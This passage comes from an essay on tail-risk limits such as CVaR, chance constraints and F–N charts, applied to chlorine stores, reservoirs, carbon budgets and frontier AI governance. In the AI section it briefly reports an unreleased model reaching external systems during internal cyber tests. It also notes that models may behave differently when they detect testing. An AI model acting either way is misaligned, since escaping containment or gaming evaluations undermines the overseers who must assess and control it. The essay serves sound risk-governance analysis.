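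Between the two lines, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of each safety measure against its benefit. The upper line is therefore a hard constraint, while risk below it, down to the lower line, works more like a penalty. A vertical line at 1,000 deaths rules out larger accidents unless they are expected less than once in a billion years.

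Suppose a chlorine store has one possible serious accident, which would kill 40 people and has a frequency of 1 in 50,000 years. At 40 deaths the chart's upper line is at 1 in 40,000 years, so the store is just admissible. If new flats nearby would raise the deaths to 100, the line would be at 1 in 100,000 years and the store would fail, though nothing inside it had changed. The authorities can refuse permission for the flats or make the operator halve the frequency, so the chart can restrict housing as well as industry.

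If the government lowered the line by a factor of ten, the store would exceed it even without the flats. The operator would have to make the accident eight times rarer or reduce the deaths from 40 to five, for example by storing less chlorine.

Changing the slope most affects the limits on the largest accidents. The Netherlands long used a steeper line than Hong Kong's as a guide, which Dutch authorities could exceed if they gave reasons. It allowed accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and the allowed frequency fell a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths. It was therefore 10 times stricter than Hong Kong's line at 10 deaths, 100 times at 100 and 1,000 times at 1,000.

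An F–N line also limits CVaR. Leaving aside accidents with more than 1,000 deaths, a plant exactly on Hong Kong's upper line would average about 56 deaths in the worst 1 in 10,000 years, so every plant that satisfies the chart also satisfies a 99.99% CVaR limit of 56 deaths. But a plant can meet that CVaR limit and still fail the chart. With the flats in place, the chlorine store has a 99.99% CVaR of only 100 × (1 / 50,000) / (1 / 10,000) = 20 deaths, yet the chart excludes it.

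### Frontier AI

Laws and company rules for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, describe the harm to avoid more precisely than its acceptable probability. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition sets the size of the loss numerically, but a chance constraint also needs a maximum probability, which the Act describes only with the word "material".

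The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves even more to the developer. A company that signs it must define tiers of risk based on what models can do, explain which tiers it will accept, allow a margin of safety, and hold back or restrict a model whose risks are unacceptable. It may also include estimates of risk in the tier definitions. It can estimate the probability and severity of harm in numbers or words. Two signatories could therefore set very different tolerances and both comply.

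OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to thresholds of model capability. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. The framework covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not state how improbable such harm must be for the risk to count as sufficiently minimised.

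In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which adopts the Californian and European definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

An accident prompted another revision in August 2026, when an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and announced it would rewrite its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also said it was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. These measures are meant to contain a model and do not specify how much risk the company accepts.

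None of the Californian law, the European code and the Preparedness Framework sets a CVaR limit or any other cap on average harm in the worst cases. Capability thresholds are hard constraints, but they do not limit probability. They make a model that passes a certain test inadmissible unless it has certain safeguards.

#### Proposals for numerical thresholds

Risk thresholds state how much risk is too much, for instance as a maximum probability of a given harm. Aviation and nuclear power have long had them, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that AI companies did not seem to use them. They recommend that developers set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, and that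 these should guide decisions more directly if risk estimates become more reliable.

In a made-up example, a model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would, without safeguards, create a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills thousands. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, the developer can release the model once safeguards prevent 90% of such attacks. If the tolerance is 1 in a million, the safeguards have to prevent 99.9%. A developer that can't show this has to remove the capability or withhold the model.

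The figure of 1 in 1,000 is hard to estimate because nobody has a record of such attacks. By the rule used earlier for policies with no observed losses, a planner would need about 30,000 years without an attack to be 95% confident that the yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000. Running a million copies of a model for a year does not help much, because the copies share the same weaknesses and face the same attackers.

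An analyst can instead multiply the probabilities that someone attempts an attack, that the model gives decisive help, that the safeguards fail and that the attack succeeds. But if experts can estimate each probability only to within a tenfold range, the highest and lowest possible results differ by a factor of 10,000. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, whereas mechanical failures, such as that of a chlorine valve, do not. And a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

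An F–N chart for AI would count only accidents and attacks that kill people, so it would leave out other harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes deceptive content and biased outputs among the risks, alongside cyberattacks.

These doubts are a reason not to use an estimated probability as the only test for release, but a capability threshold still depends on probability. Anyone who requires safeguards for a model at one level of skill but not at a lower one has judged how likely harm is at each. Stating that judgement as a number, even one that is uncertain by a factor of 100, lets other people see and dispute it.

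### Who chooses, and on what grounds

| Case | Kind of rule | Who sets the tolerance | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon budgets | Probability limit | Governments agreed the temperatures; users of the budgets pick the probability | Harm avoided, and what is still achievable |
| Brazil's reservoirs | Penalty on CVaR | A government committee, after consultation | Continuity with current practice |
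| Hong Kong's hazardous sites | Probability limits, with a band for weighing costs | The government | Larger accidents must be rarer |
| Frontier AI | Capability thresholds | Mostly the developers | Severity of possible harm |

The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits countries to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, but it doesn't specify how likely success should be. A government can therefore use a carbon budget that gives a 50% chance of staying within a temperature limit while its critics use one that gives a 67% chance, and both can call their plans consistent with the treaty. At the start of 2026, the two budgets differed by 50 billion tonnes of CO2, more than a year of global emissions.

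Brazil's procedure is the easiest to check. CMSE (2025) set a sequence of study, public consultation and decision, and the technical committee publishes its formula, scenarios and results. Anyone, including respondents who wanted a lower weight, could see how a lower weight would affect reservoirs and prices. But continuity is a weak argument for any particular level, because it would have supported (15,30) just as well if that pair had been in force.

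Banks and insurers also work to levels their regulators set, and their shareholders' capital absorbs the first losses. An AI developer has more freedom to set its own levels. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The company earns the revenue from a release, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no part in the decision. Hong Kong deals with a similar conflict between a plant's owner and its neighbours by having the government set the limit on its chart.

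Developers may eventually accept an outside standard. OpenAI promised in a policy statement to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to seek compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Voluntary standards could bring the companies' tolerances closer together, but the companies would still choose how much risk other people bear.

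## Should a tail limit be a hard constraint at all?

Even a well-chosen hard limit has a cutoff, and many decision theorists object to cutoffs of any kind. Suppose the limit on CVaR is 50. A policy with a CVaR of 49.9 is admissible, and the planner then ignores its tail losses when comparing it with safer policies. A policy with a CVaR of 50.1 is inadmissible even if its benefit is a thousand times larger.

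The standard alternative is to maximise expected utility. The planner assigns each outcome a utility, a number that reflects both benefits and losses, and picks the policy with the highest mean utility. These utilities can reflect a strong dislike of disasters, since one loss of 400 can count for far more than 100 losses of 4. Rockafellar, who favours CVaR for constraints, sees no difference in principle between an objective and a constraint, and notes that the choice of which quantity to optimise can be somewhat arbitrary. Anyone who defends a hard limit therefore has to explain why the constrained quantity should have absolute priority over the optimised one.

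### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. The axiom most relevant to tail limits is independence. Under this axiom, a planner who prefers policy P to policy Q should also prefer a coin toss between P and some other policy R to a coin toss between Q and R. The two tosses differ only when the coin doesn't select R, and in that case the planner would rather have P.

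A limit of 35 on 95% CVaR violates this axiom. Of the policies used earlier, B loses 10 with probability 10%, C loses 40 with probability 4%, and D loses 400 with probability 0.5%.

| Option | Benefit | CVaR at 95% | Admissible at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| C | 8 | 32 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and D | 8 | 29.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between C and D | 9 | 36 | No |

The planner prefers C to B, but has to choose the toss between B and D over the toss between C and D. A defender of the limit can correctly reply that it caps the total of bad outcomes, and that the chance of D uses up so much of the allowance that C no longer fits. But the planner's choice between B and C then depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, which the axiom forbids.

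A hard limit also violates the continuity axiom, under which a small enough change in probabilities should not reverse a strict preference. With a limit of exactly 32, C is the best policy, but adding a one in a billion chance of getting D instead makes it inadmissible.

Some researchers hoped to find a utility function that would reproduce the choices of a planner with a chance constraint. LaValle (1986), in *On the “Bayesability” of chance-constrained programming problems*, proved that no such function exists for a problem with finitely many options if the strategy that is best without the limit might miss one of the goals the limit protects. So the two approaches differ in exactly the cases where the limit might matter.

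### When free information makes things worse

A planner can choose between a risky policy with a benefit of 10 and a 4% chance of losing 100, and a safe policy with a benefit of 5. The limit on 90% CVaR is 50. The risky policy's CVaR is 0.04 × 100 / 0.10 = 40, which is within the limit, so the planner chooses it for its larger benefit.

Now someone offers the planner a free test. With probability 0.2, it shows that the chance of a loss is really 20%. Otherwise, it shows that no loss can happen. If the test shows a 20% chance, losses of 100 fill the whole 10% tail, so the CVaR is 100 and the planner has to switch to the safe policy. The expected benefit with the test is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, compared with 10 without it. The planner would therefore do better to refuse the test, and would give up as much as 1 unit of benefit to avoid it.

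But the test also reduces the mean loss from 4 to 0. Without the test, a planner who subtracts the mean loss from the benefit takes the risky policy and scores 6. With the test, this planner makes the same choices as the planner with the limit and scores 9. The test looks harmful only because the planner with the limit ignores reductions in loss below the limit.

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found this problem in the basic chance-constrained model. In Blau's example, both partial and perfect information have negative value, and perfect information is the worse of the two. To see how information can have negative value, suppose the next flood will be 1, 2 or 3 metres high with equal probability, flood walls of those heights cost 1, 2 and 6, and the rule allows at most a 50% chance that the flood will overtop the wall.

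| Forecast | Wall built | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 metres | 2 |
| Whether the flood will reach 3 metres | 3 metres if it will, otherwise 1 metre | 2.67 |
| Exact height | Equal to the flood | 3 |

With an exact forecast, the authority can no longer rely on a permitted chance of failure, so it must build the expensive wall whenever a 3-metre flood is coming. If nobody can build a 3-metre wall, a forecast of such a flood leaves no admissible policy. Climate targets have the same problem, because research that reveals stronger warming can rule out every remaining path.

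Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, disputed the argument. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), they write that Blau "believes" the results lead to a dilemma. They also complain that Blau only hints at the wider contrast between Bayesian and classical statistics, which some of the objections depend on.

The argument continued for more than a decade. In 1985 R. Jagannathan used a utility function to give information a non-negative value in such problems. LaValle replied in 1987 that this changed the problem, so the non-negative value did not refute Blau. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) offered a counterexample to part of LaValle's reasoning. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained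 problem.

The objectors had the stronger argument. A utility function can remove the anomaly, but the planner then no longer follows the original limit.

### Applying the limit to the whole plan

In 1988 Peter Wakker showed that information can hurt a planner who violates independence, correctly predicts later choices and ignores outcomes that are no longer possible. A defender of tail limits can drop the third condition and have the planner keep counting those outcomes. The limit would then apply once, to the whole plan, and the planner would carry out the plan regardless of what they learned later.

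In the example, the plan "choose the risky policy whatever the test shows" has a CVaR of 40, so it satisfies the limit of 50 and still gives a benefit of 10. The table compares the two ways of applying the limit, ignoring random choices.

| Limit on 90% CVaR | Benefit without the test | With the test, limit reapplied after the news | With the test, limit on the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 40 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
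| 40 to just under 100 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 or more | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A free test cannot lower the benefit under a limit on the whole plan, because the planner can ignore the result. Under a reapplied limit it can, but only for a middle range of tolerances. If the limit is below 40, the test is valuable under either rule, since a good result makes the risky policy admissible.

However, a limit on the whole plan has costs of its own. With a limit of 50, the planner ignores a free warning and accepts a 20% chance of losing 100 to gain an extra benefit of 5. The only justification is that the test might have given good news, which is little comfort to anyone exposed to the loss. (The drone that flies on through a storm raises the same problem.)

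Auditing also becomes harder. An inspector who arrives after the bad news sees a policy with a CVaR of 100 and needs a record of what the planner would have done after good news. Without that record, anyone who breaches the limit can claim to be in the unlucky branch of a prudent plan. It is unclear, too, when a plan begins. A planner who dates it from before an earlier piece of good luck can make almost any present risk look small.

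Philosophers call sticking to a plan resolute choice. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts how later choices will go and plans around them, and would refuse the test under a reapplied limit of 50. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends both approaches for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes, while Rachael Briggs argues that the sophisticated approach cannot make such people's choices over time rational. Both approaches have a drawback for a planner with a tail limit, who either ignores the test's warning or never receives it.

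### Inconsistent verdicts on accidents

F–N charts, which cap how often accidents may kill N or more people, have a related problem. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with two systems. One kills 10 people once in 10 years, and the other kills 100 people once in 100 years. The criterion line allows accidents with N or more deaths up to 1/N times a year, so each system is just tolerable. A regulator who judges them together should double the line and find the pair just tolerable too. But the combined frequency reaches at most 55% of the doubled line, so the pair appears to be well below the limit.

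If both accidents became 50% more frequent, each plant would fail by itself, but the pair would reach only 82.5% of the doubled line and pass. An operator could therefore make two failing plants pass by presenting them as one. If the line were instead left unchanged for the pair, two plants that each just pass would fail together, at 110% of the line, so an operator could pass by splitting a site in two.

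The chart also uses only the point where a system comes closest to the line. A system that follows this line all the way from 1 death to 100 counts as just tolerable, and so does the system with one accident of 10 deaths every 10 years, but on average the first kills about 5.2 people a year and the second kills one.

Evans and Verlander would minimise expected disutility, meaning the average total harm from accidents. If the harm assigned to each accident depends only on its own death toll, the total is the sum over all accidents, so grouping the plants differently does not change it. Regulators who especially dislike large accidents can make the assigned harm rise faster than the number of deaths.

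A CVaR limit passes half of the consistency test. Because CVaR is subadditive, two systems that each meet a limit also meet twice that limit together. But two systems that each fail the limit can also pass together. Two independent projects like C each have a 95% CVaR of 32, above a limit of 30, but their combined CVaR is about 41, well below the doubled limit of 60. An investor would call this diversification, since gains on one project can pay for losses on the other. The case for allowing it is much weaker when the losses are deaths, because people living beside one plant are no safer when a distant plant runs safely.

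### Delegation and audit

The strongest practical defence of a hard limit is that someone other than the planner can apply it. A board cannot write down its utility for every outcome, but it can give each trader, engineer or manager a risk measure, a confidence level and a limit. An auditor can then check the losses without agreeing with the board or the person being audited about how much the benefits are worth.

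A penalty does not allow this separation. Suppose a firm approves any policy whose benefit exceeds half its CVaR. D has a benefit of 10 and a 95% CVaR of 40, so it fails. If the manager who wants D reports a benefit of 25, it passes. Under a hard limit of 35, D fails whatever benefit the manager reports.

A hard limit also protects against honest mistakes. Someone who searches through many policies for the best one tends to pick one whose benefits are overestimated. With a penalty, a large enough overestimate can justify any tail risk, while a hard limit caps the tail risk however wrong the benefit estimates are. The limit doesn't protect against errors in estimating the losses. A manager who can understate D's tail will get D past either rule, so the limit works best when someone independent estimates the losses.

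Believers in expected utility can accept all of this. For a board that maximises expected utility, the best available rule to give a fallible agent may be a hard limit, even though the board would not follow that rule if it could make every decision itself. The independence axiom applies to the board's own preferences, not to every instruction it gives. But this defence doesn't justify treating the limit as absolute. The board should be willing to grant an exception when it has better information than it expected.

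### Harms that should not be traded

Another defence of a hard limit is that benefits to some people cannot always make up for harms to others. The benefits of a chlorine plant go mainly to its owners and customers, while its neighbours bear the risk of a leak. If the neighbours have not agreed to that risk, doubling the owners' profits does not make it more acceptable. A planner who adds up everyone's utilities misses this, because a large enough gain to some people will outweigh any finite harm to others.

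But refusing every trade of lives for benefits would forbid any activity that might kill a bystander, including driving. A workable limit has to permit some risk, and critics reply that the planner is then still trading lives for benefits. Defenders can answer that the limit sets how much risk one person may impose on another, which depends on what the exposed person can reasonably be asked to accept and need not depend on the size of the benefit.

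That answer supports a limit, but not obviously one on CVaR. The CVaR of total deaths is the same whether the risk is spread over a city or falls on one street. A limit meant to protect people from unfair exposure should cap the risk to each person, perhaps alongside a cap on the total.

Regulators often allow for exceptions. In the framework Risktec describes, risk in the highest band "cannot be justified save in extraordinary circumstances".

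### Ruin

A planner who goes bankrupt or dies loses every later opportunity. Suppose that each year an investment has a 95% chance of growing by 50% and a 5% chance of losing everything. The mean return is 42.5%, so someone who maximises expected wealth stakes everything every year. After 50 years, their chance of having any money left is about 8%.

Expected utility can avoid this result without a hard limit. An investor with logarithmic utility, for whom losing everything is infinitely bad, would stake 85% of wealth each year and keep the rest safe. More generally, a planner can count the value of lost opportunities as part of the loss. A hard limit is more attractive when nobody can estimate that value beyond knowing that it is very large, as with the survival of a city or a species.

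But the usual one-year limits do not fit this argument well. A 0.5% chance of ruin each year becomes a chance of about 39% over 100 years. To prevent ruin, a planner has to limit the probability over the whole period and track how much of that limit earlier choices have used.

### Penalties and limits on utility

A penalty proportional to tail risk removes the jump at the cutoff. In the information example, suppose the planner subtracts 0.1 times CVaR from the benefit. The risky policy scores 10 − 4 = 6 before the test. After bad news it scores 0, so the planner takes the safe policy, which scores 5. After good news the risky policy scores 10. The average score with the test is 9, so the test is now worth 9 − 6 = 3.

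A free test can never lower the average of these scores, because CVaR is concave in lotteries. Even if the planner ignores the result, the average CVaR after the test is no higher than the CVaR before it. Adapting to the result can only raise the average score further.

The problem can return if the planner judges the whole plan by its overall CVaR. Suppose a risky policy has a benefit of 6, and a test shows whether its losses follow B or F, two patterns used earlier. Each pattern has a 95% CVaR of 10, but an even mixture of them has a CVaR of 12.5. A safe policy has a benefit of 4.9. After either result, the risky policy scores 5, so the planner prefers it. But a plan that takes it after either result has the mixture's CVaR and scores 4.75, so the planner would have done better to take the safe policy without the test.

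A penalty on the probability of a breach, or on the mean overshoot above a threshold, avoids this too, because both are averages over outcomes and so fit expected utility. Climate economists call this kind of approach cost-risk analysis. But if the penalty depends only on whether warming exceeds a target, a planner who learns that the target is out of reach has no reason to cut emissions. A penalty on the overshoot still gives the planner a reason, because it rises with any further warming.

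A planner can instead limit expected utility, as Armstrong and Brigo recommend for traders who do not bear their largest losses, but such a limit still has a cutoff. In the information example, the expected squared loss is 400 before the test and 2,000 after bad news, so a limit of 500 would make the free test just as unwelcome. Blau's problem therefore comes from reapplying a cutoff after the news, and it will arise with any measure that can rise after bad news.

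### Weighting outcomes by rank

Rank-dependent theories still give special weight to bad outcomes but have no cutoff. John Quiggin published one in 1982, and Menahem Yaari another in 1987. The planner ranks outcomes from worst to best and gives each a weight that depends on its rank as well as its probability. A function h sets the weights. If a policy loses an amount with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, the loss receives weight h(p).

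As Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, explain, Quiggin's theory becomes expected utility when h(p) = p and Yaari's theory when utility is linear. CVaR is the case with linear utility and

h(p) = min(p / (1 − β), 1).

At 95%, D's loss of 400 has a probability of 0.005 and a weight of 0.1, which again gives 40. VaR follows the same pattern, with a weight that jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 1 − β, according to *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026).

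The table subtracts the weighted loss from the benefit of each policy.

| Weight h(p) | A | B | C | D | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (the mean) | 2 | 5 | 6.4 | 8 | D |
| √p | 2 | 2.8 | 0 | −18.3 | B |
| min(p / 0.05, 1) (95% CVaR) | 2 | −4 | −24 | −30 | A |

A planner can therefore express anything from indifference to extreme caution by changing h, and a large enough benefit can still compensate for any of these losses.

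Rank-dependent theories replace the independence axiom with a weaker one, which *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) calls comonotonic independence. Mixing a third position into two others must preserve their ranking if all three rise and fall together. Mixing here means dividing money between positions instead of tossing a coin to choose one. If all three do badly in the same cases, the third cannot hedge either of the others, so it gives no reason to change their ranking. Yaari's version, which the Experimental Economics Center (2006) sets out, mixes outcomes of the same rank rather than their probabilities.

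A planner who wants CVaR in particular has to accept an aversion to concentration, meaning a dislike of losses that strike together in the same tail event. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* that any measure with this property depends only on CVaR and the mean. Adding monotonicity, translation invariance and a mild continuity condition leaves only CVaR. Aversion to concentration suits a banking supervisor, who worries most about losses that coincide, better than a regulator who cares equally about each accident.

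#### Is it rational to weight by rank?

Economists mostly used these theories to describe how people behave. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012) that such behaviour can also be rational. In her view, what someone should do depends on how much they value each outcome, how likely each outcome is, and how far they choose to put a secure minimum ahead of the chance of something much better. Expected utility allows only one choice on the last point.

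In Buchak's theory, a gamble is worth its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p², a coin toss for 100 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, compared with 50 under expected utility. CVaR corresponds to an extreme version of r that, at a confidence level of 95%, gives no weight to improvements with a probability of 95% or less.

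Strictly speaking, CVaR does not fit Buchak's theory because it ignores improvements outside the tail. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that the theory requires r to be strictly increasing, so that every possible improvement counts. Easwaran's extension allows the worst outcome to have infinite weight, so a planner can give absolute priority to avoiding it while still valuing improvements elsewhere.

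Richard Pettigrew objects to Buchak's rule on the grounds that the values people assign to gambles are estimates, and that expected utility gives better ones. In an example with three bets on a coin, the squared errors add up to about 5,000 under expected utility and 6,250 under Buchak's rule, whichever side comes up. Buchak replies that worse estimates in this sense do not lead anyone to choose an act that turns out worse in every case.

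Briggs makes the more practical objection that, under rank-dependent theories, part of a plan has no stable value of its own, because its weight depends on how the rest of the plan might turn out. Buchak accepts that the theory has real drawbacks, but thinks people who follow it can still simplify their decisions. The problem could be serious in an organisation, because a department cannot properly judge its own project without knowing what the others are doing. A board that adopts such a theory may therefore still have to give its departments simple limits.

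### What each view implies for the tolerance

On the expected-utility view, a limit should reflect the rate at which the planner is willing to trade benefit against tail risk. In a convex problem, the right limit is the one whose shadow price equals that rate. The limit should change if benefits or costs change, and the planner should recalculate it when new information arrives.

If the reason for a tail limit is that a board delegates decisions to an agent, the right tolerance depends on the agent. Suppose four out of five proposals just above the limit would gain 2 each and the fifth would lose 10. Approving them all would lose 0.4 per proposal on average, so the board should keep the limit. If better checks cut the bad proposals to one in ten, approving them all would gain 0.8 on average, and the board should loosen it. The agent should have no power to change the limit, and any exception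 should need approval from someone who does not profit from it.

If the aim is to protect people who have not agreed to a risk, the tolerance should be based on what each of them can be asked to bear, and a more profitable project would not justify loosening it.

To prevent ruin, a planner must set the tolerance for the whole period at stake. To keep the chance of ruin below 1% over a century, the planner can allow only about 0.01% a year, one-fiftieth of the 0.5% in the earlier example.

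For someone who accepts a rank-dependent theory, choosing β means deciding how large a share of bad outcomes deserves special weight. That choice expresses an attitude to risk, so evidence about losses cannot determine it. The theory does not require ω, so a planner who sets one needs a separate reason, such as the need to delegate.
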